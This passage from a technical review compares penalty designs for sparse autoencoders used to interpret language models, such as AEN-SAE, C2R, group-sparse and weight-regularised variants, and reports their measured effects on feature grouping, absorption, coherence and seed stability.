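hᵢ − hⱼ = [(dᵢ − dⱼ)ᵀr − λ₁(wᵢ − wⱼ)]/(2λ₂),

where r is the reconstruction error. For two identical atoms the first term is zero, but the second is not. With λ₁ = 0.001, λ₂ = 0.0001 and weights of 1 and 1.2, the activations differ by exactly 1. If they sum to 3, they are 2 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 1.5. If they sum to less than 1, the latent with the larger weight is inactive. Its running average then falls, which raises its weight again, so a small initial difference between two copies can grow.

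The experiments do not test grouping directly either. That would require finding latents with similar atoms and comparing their activations on the same tokens. Chaudhry and colleagues measured how evenly the latents fire. On Pythia with about 128 active latents, the tenth of latents that fired most often accounted for 86% of all firing in the TopK SAE and 48% in the AEN-SAE. More even firing does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. As Chaudhry and colleagues note, some concepts in natural language are vastly more common than others, so a correct dictionary should have very uneven firing rates.

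Their other evidence is the coherence of the dictionary, which they interpret inconsistently, each time in favour of their method. On Pythia with about 32 active latents, the 90th percentile of coherence was 0.628 for the AEN-SAE and 0.329 for TopK, and they mark the higher value as better. On Llama, where it was 0.143 and 0.313 respectively, they mark the lower value as better. The maximum coherence is easier to interpret, since a value near 1 means there are near-duplicate atoms. It was lower for the AEN-SAE on both models, but on Llama it rose from 0.585 with about 32 active latents to 0.989 with about 128.

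Chaudhry and colleagues left the question of whether people can interpret the latents to future work. They also did not test whether different seeds produce the same atoms. No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of the AEN-SAE.

### Other penalties on similar latents

Other recent SAEs penalise similar latents in ways that discourage sharing. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, designed a penalty against feature splitting and absorption. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar atom and adds

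c²(|Zᵢ| + |Zⱼ|),

where c is the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zᵢ holds the activations of latent i on all tokens in a training batch, and |Zᵢ| is the square root of the sum of their squares. As in the group lasso, this length is not squared, which changes what the penalty favours.

Suppose a concept has an activation of 1 on each of 100 tokens, and two latents with identical atoms can represent it. The table shows the penalty for three ways of dividing these activations between the latents, before multiplying by the penalty's strength.

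| Division of the concept | Lasso | Squared penalty | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on all 100 tokens | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Each latent fires on 50 different tokens | 100 | 100 | 14.1 |
| Both fire at half strength on all tokens | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The squared penalty favours two latents that share the concept on every token, which is the grouping effect. The sum of lengths penalises dividing the tokens between latents but neither penalises nor rewards sharing the concept evenly. The factor c² then favours atoms that point in different directions.

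Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B. It reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed less accurately. In smaller tests on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, the penalty also lowered absorption. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it could suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar.

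*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applied group penalties to image-text and music-text embeddings. One of its variants had the fewest dead latents and the most latents that fired for both types of data.

Two other methods penalise the overlap between similar latents' atoms rather than their activations. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared inner products of all pairs of atoms to the loss. Choi and colleagues penalise only similar atoms that are active on the same input. On Pythia-160M, this reduced the number of near-duplicate atoms from 3,191 to zero. Across four vision and language models, agreement between seeds was higher with their full method than the average for six types of SAE, by 17.6% for atoms and 35.9% for activations. Their method has no squared penalty on activations, and at the largest dictionary size it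 took about ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) tested a penalty that discourages even sharing. It divides the sum of the absolute activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 for activations of (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty favours concentrating activation in one latent.

A squared penalty can also apply to an SAE's weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied one to TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-70M that Chaudhry and colleagues used. About 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE with 40 active latents. The share of surviving latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Adding a surviving latent's atom to the model's activations changed the generated text in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, compared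 with 6.3% without the penalty. The 13.0% covers only the 62% of sampled latents that received a valid description. The paper suggests that most of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary, but it did not test an unpenalised SAE of that size.
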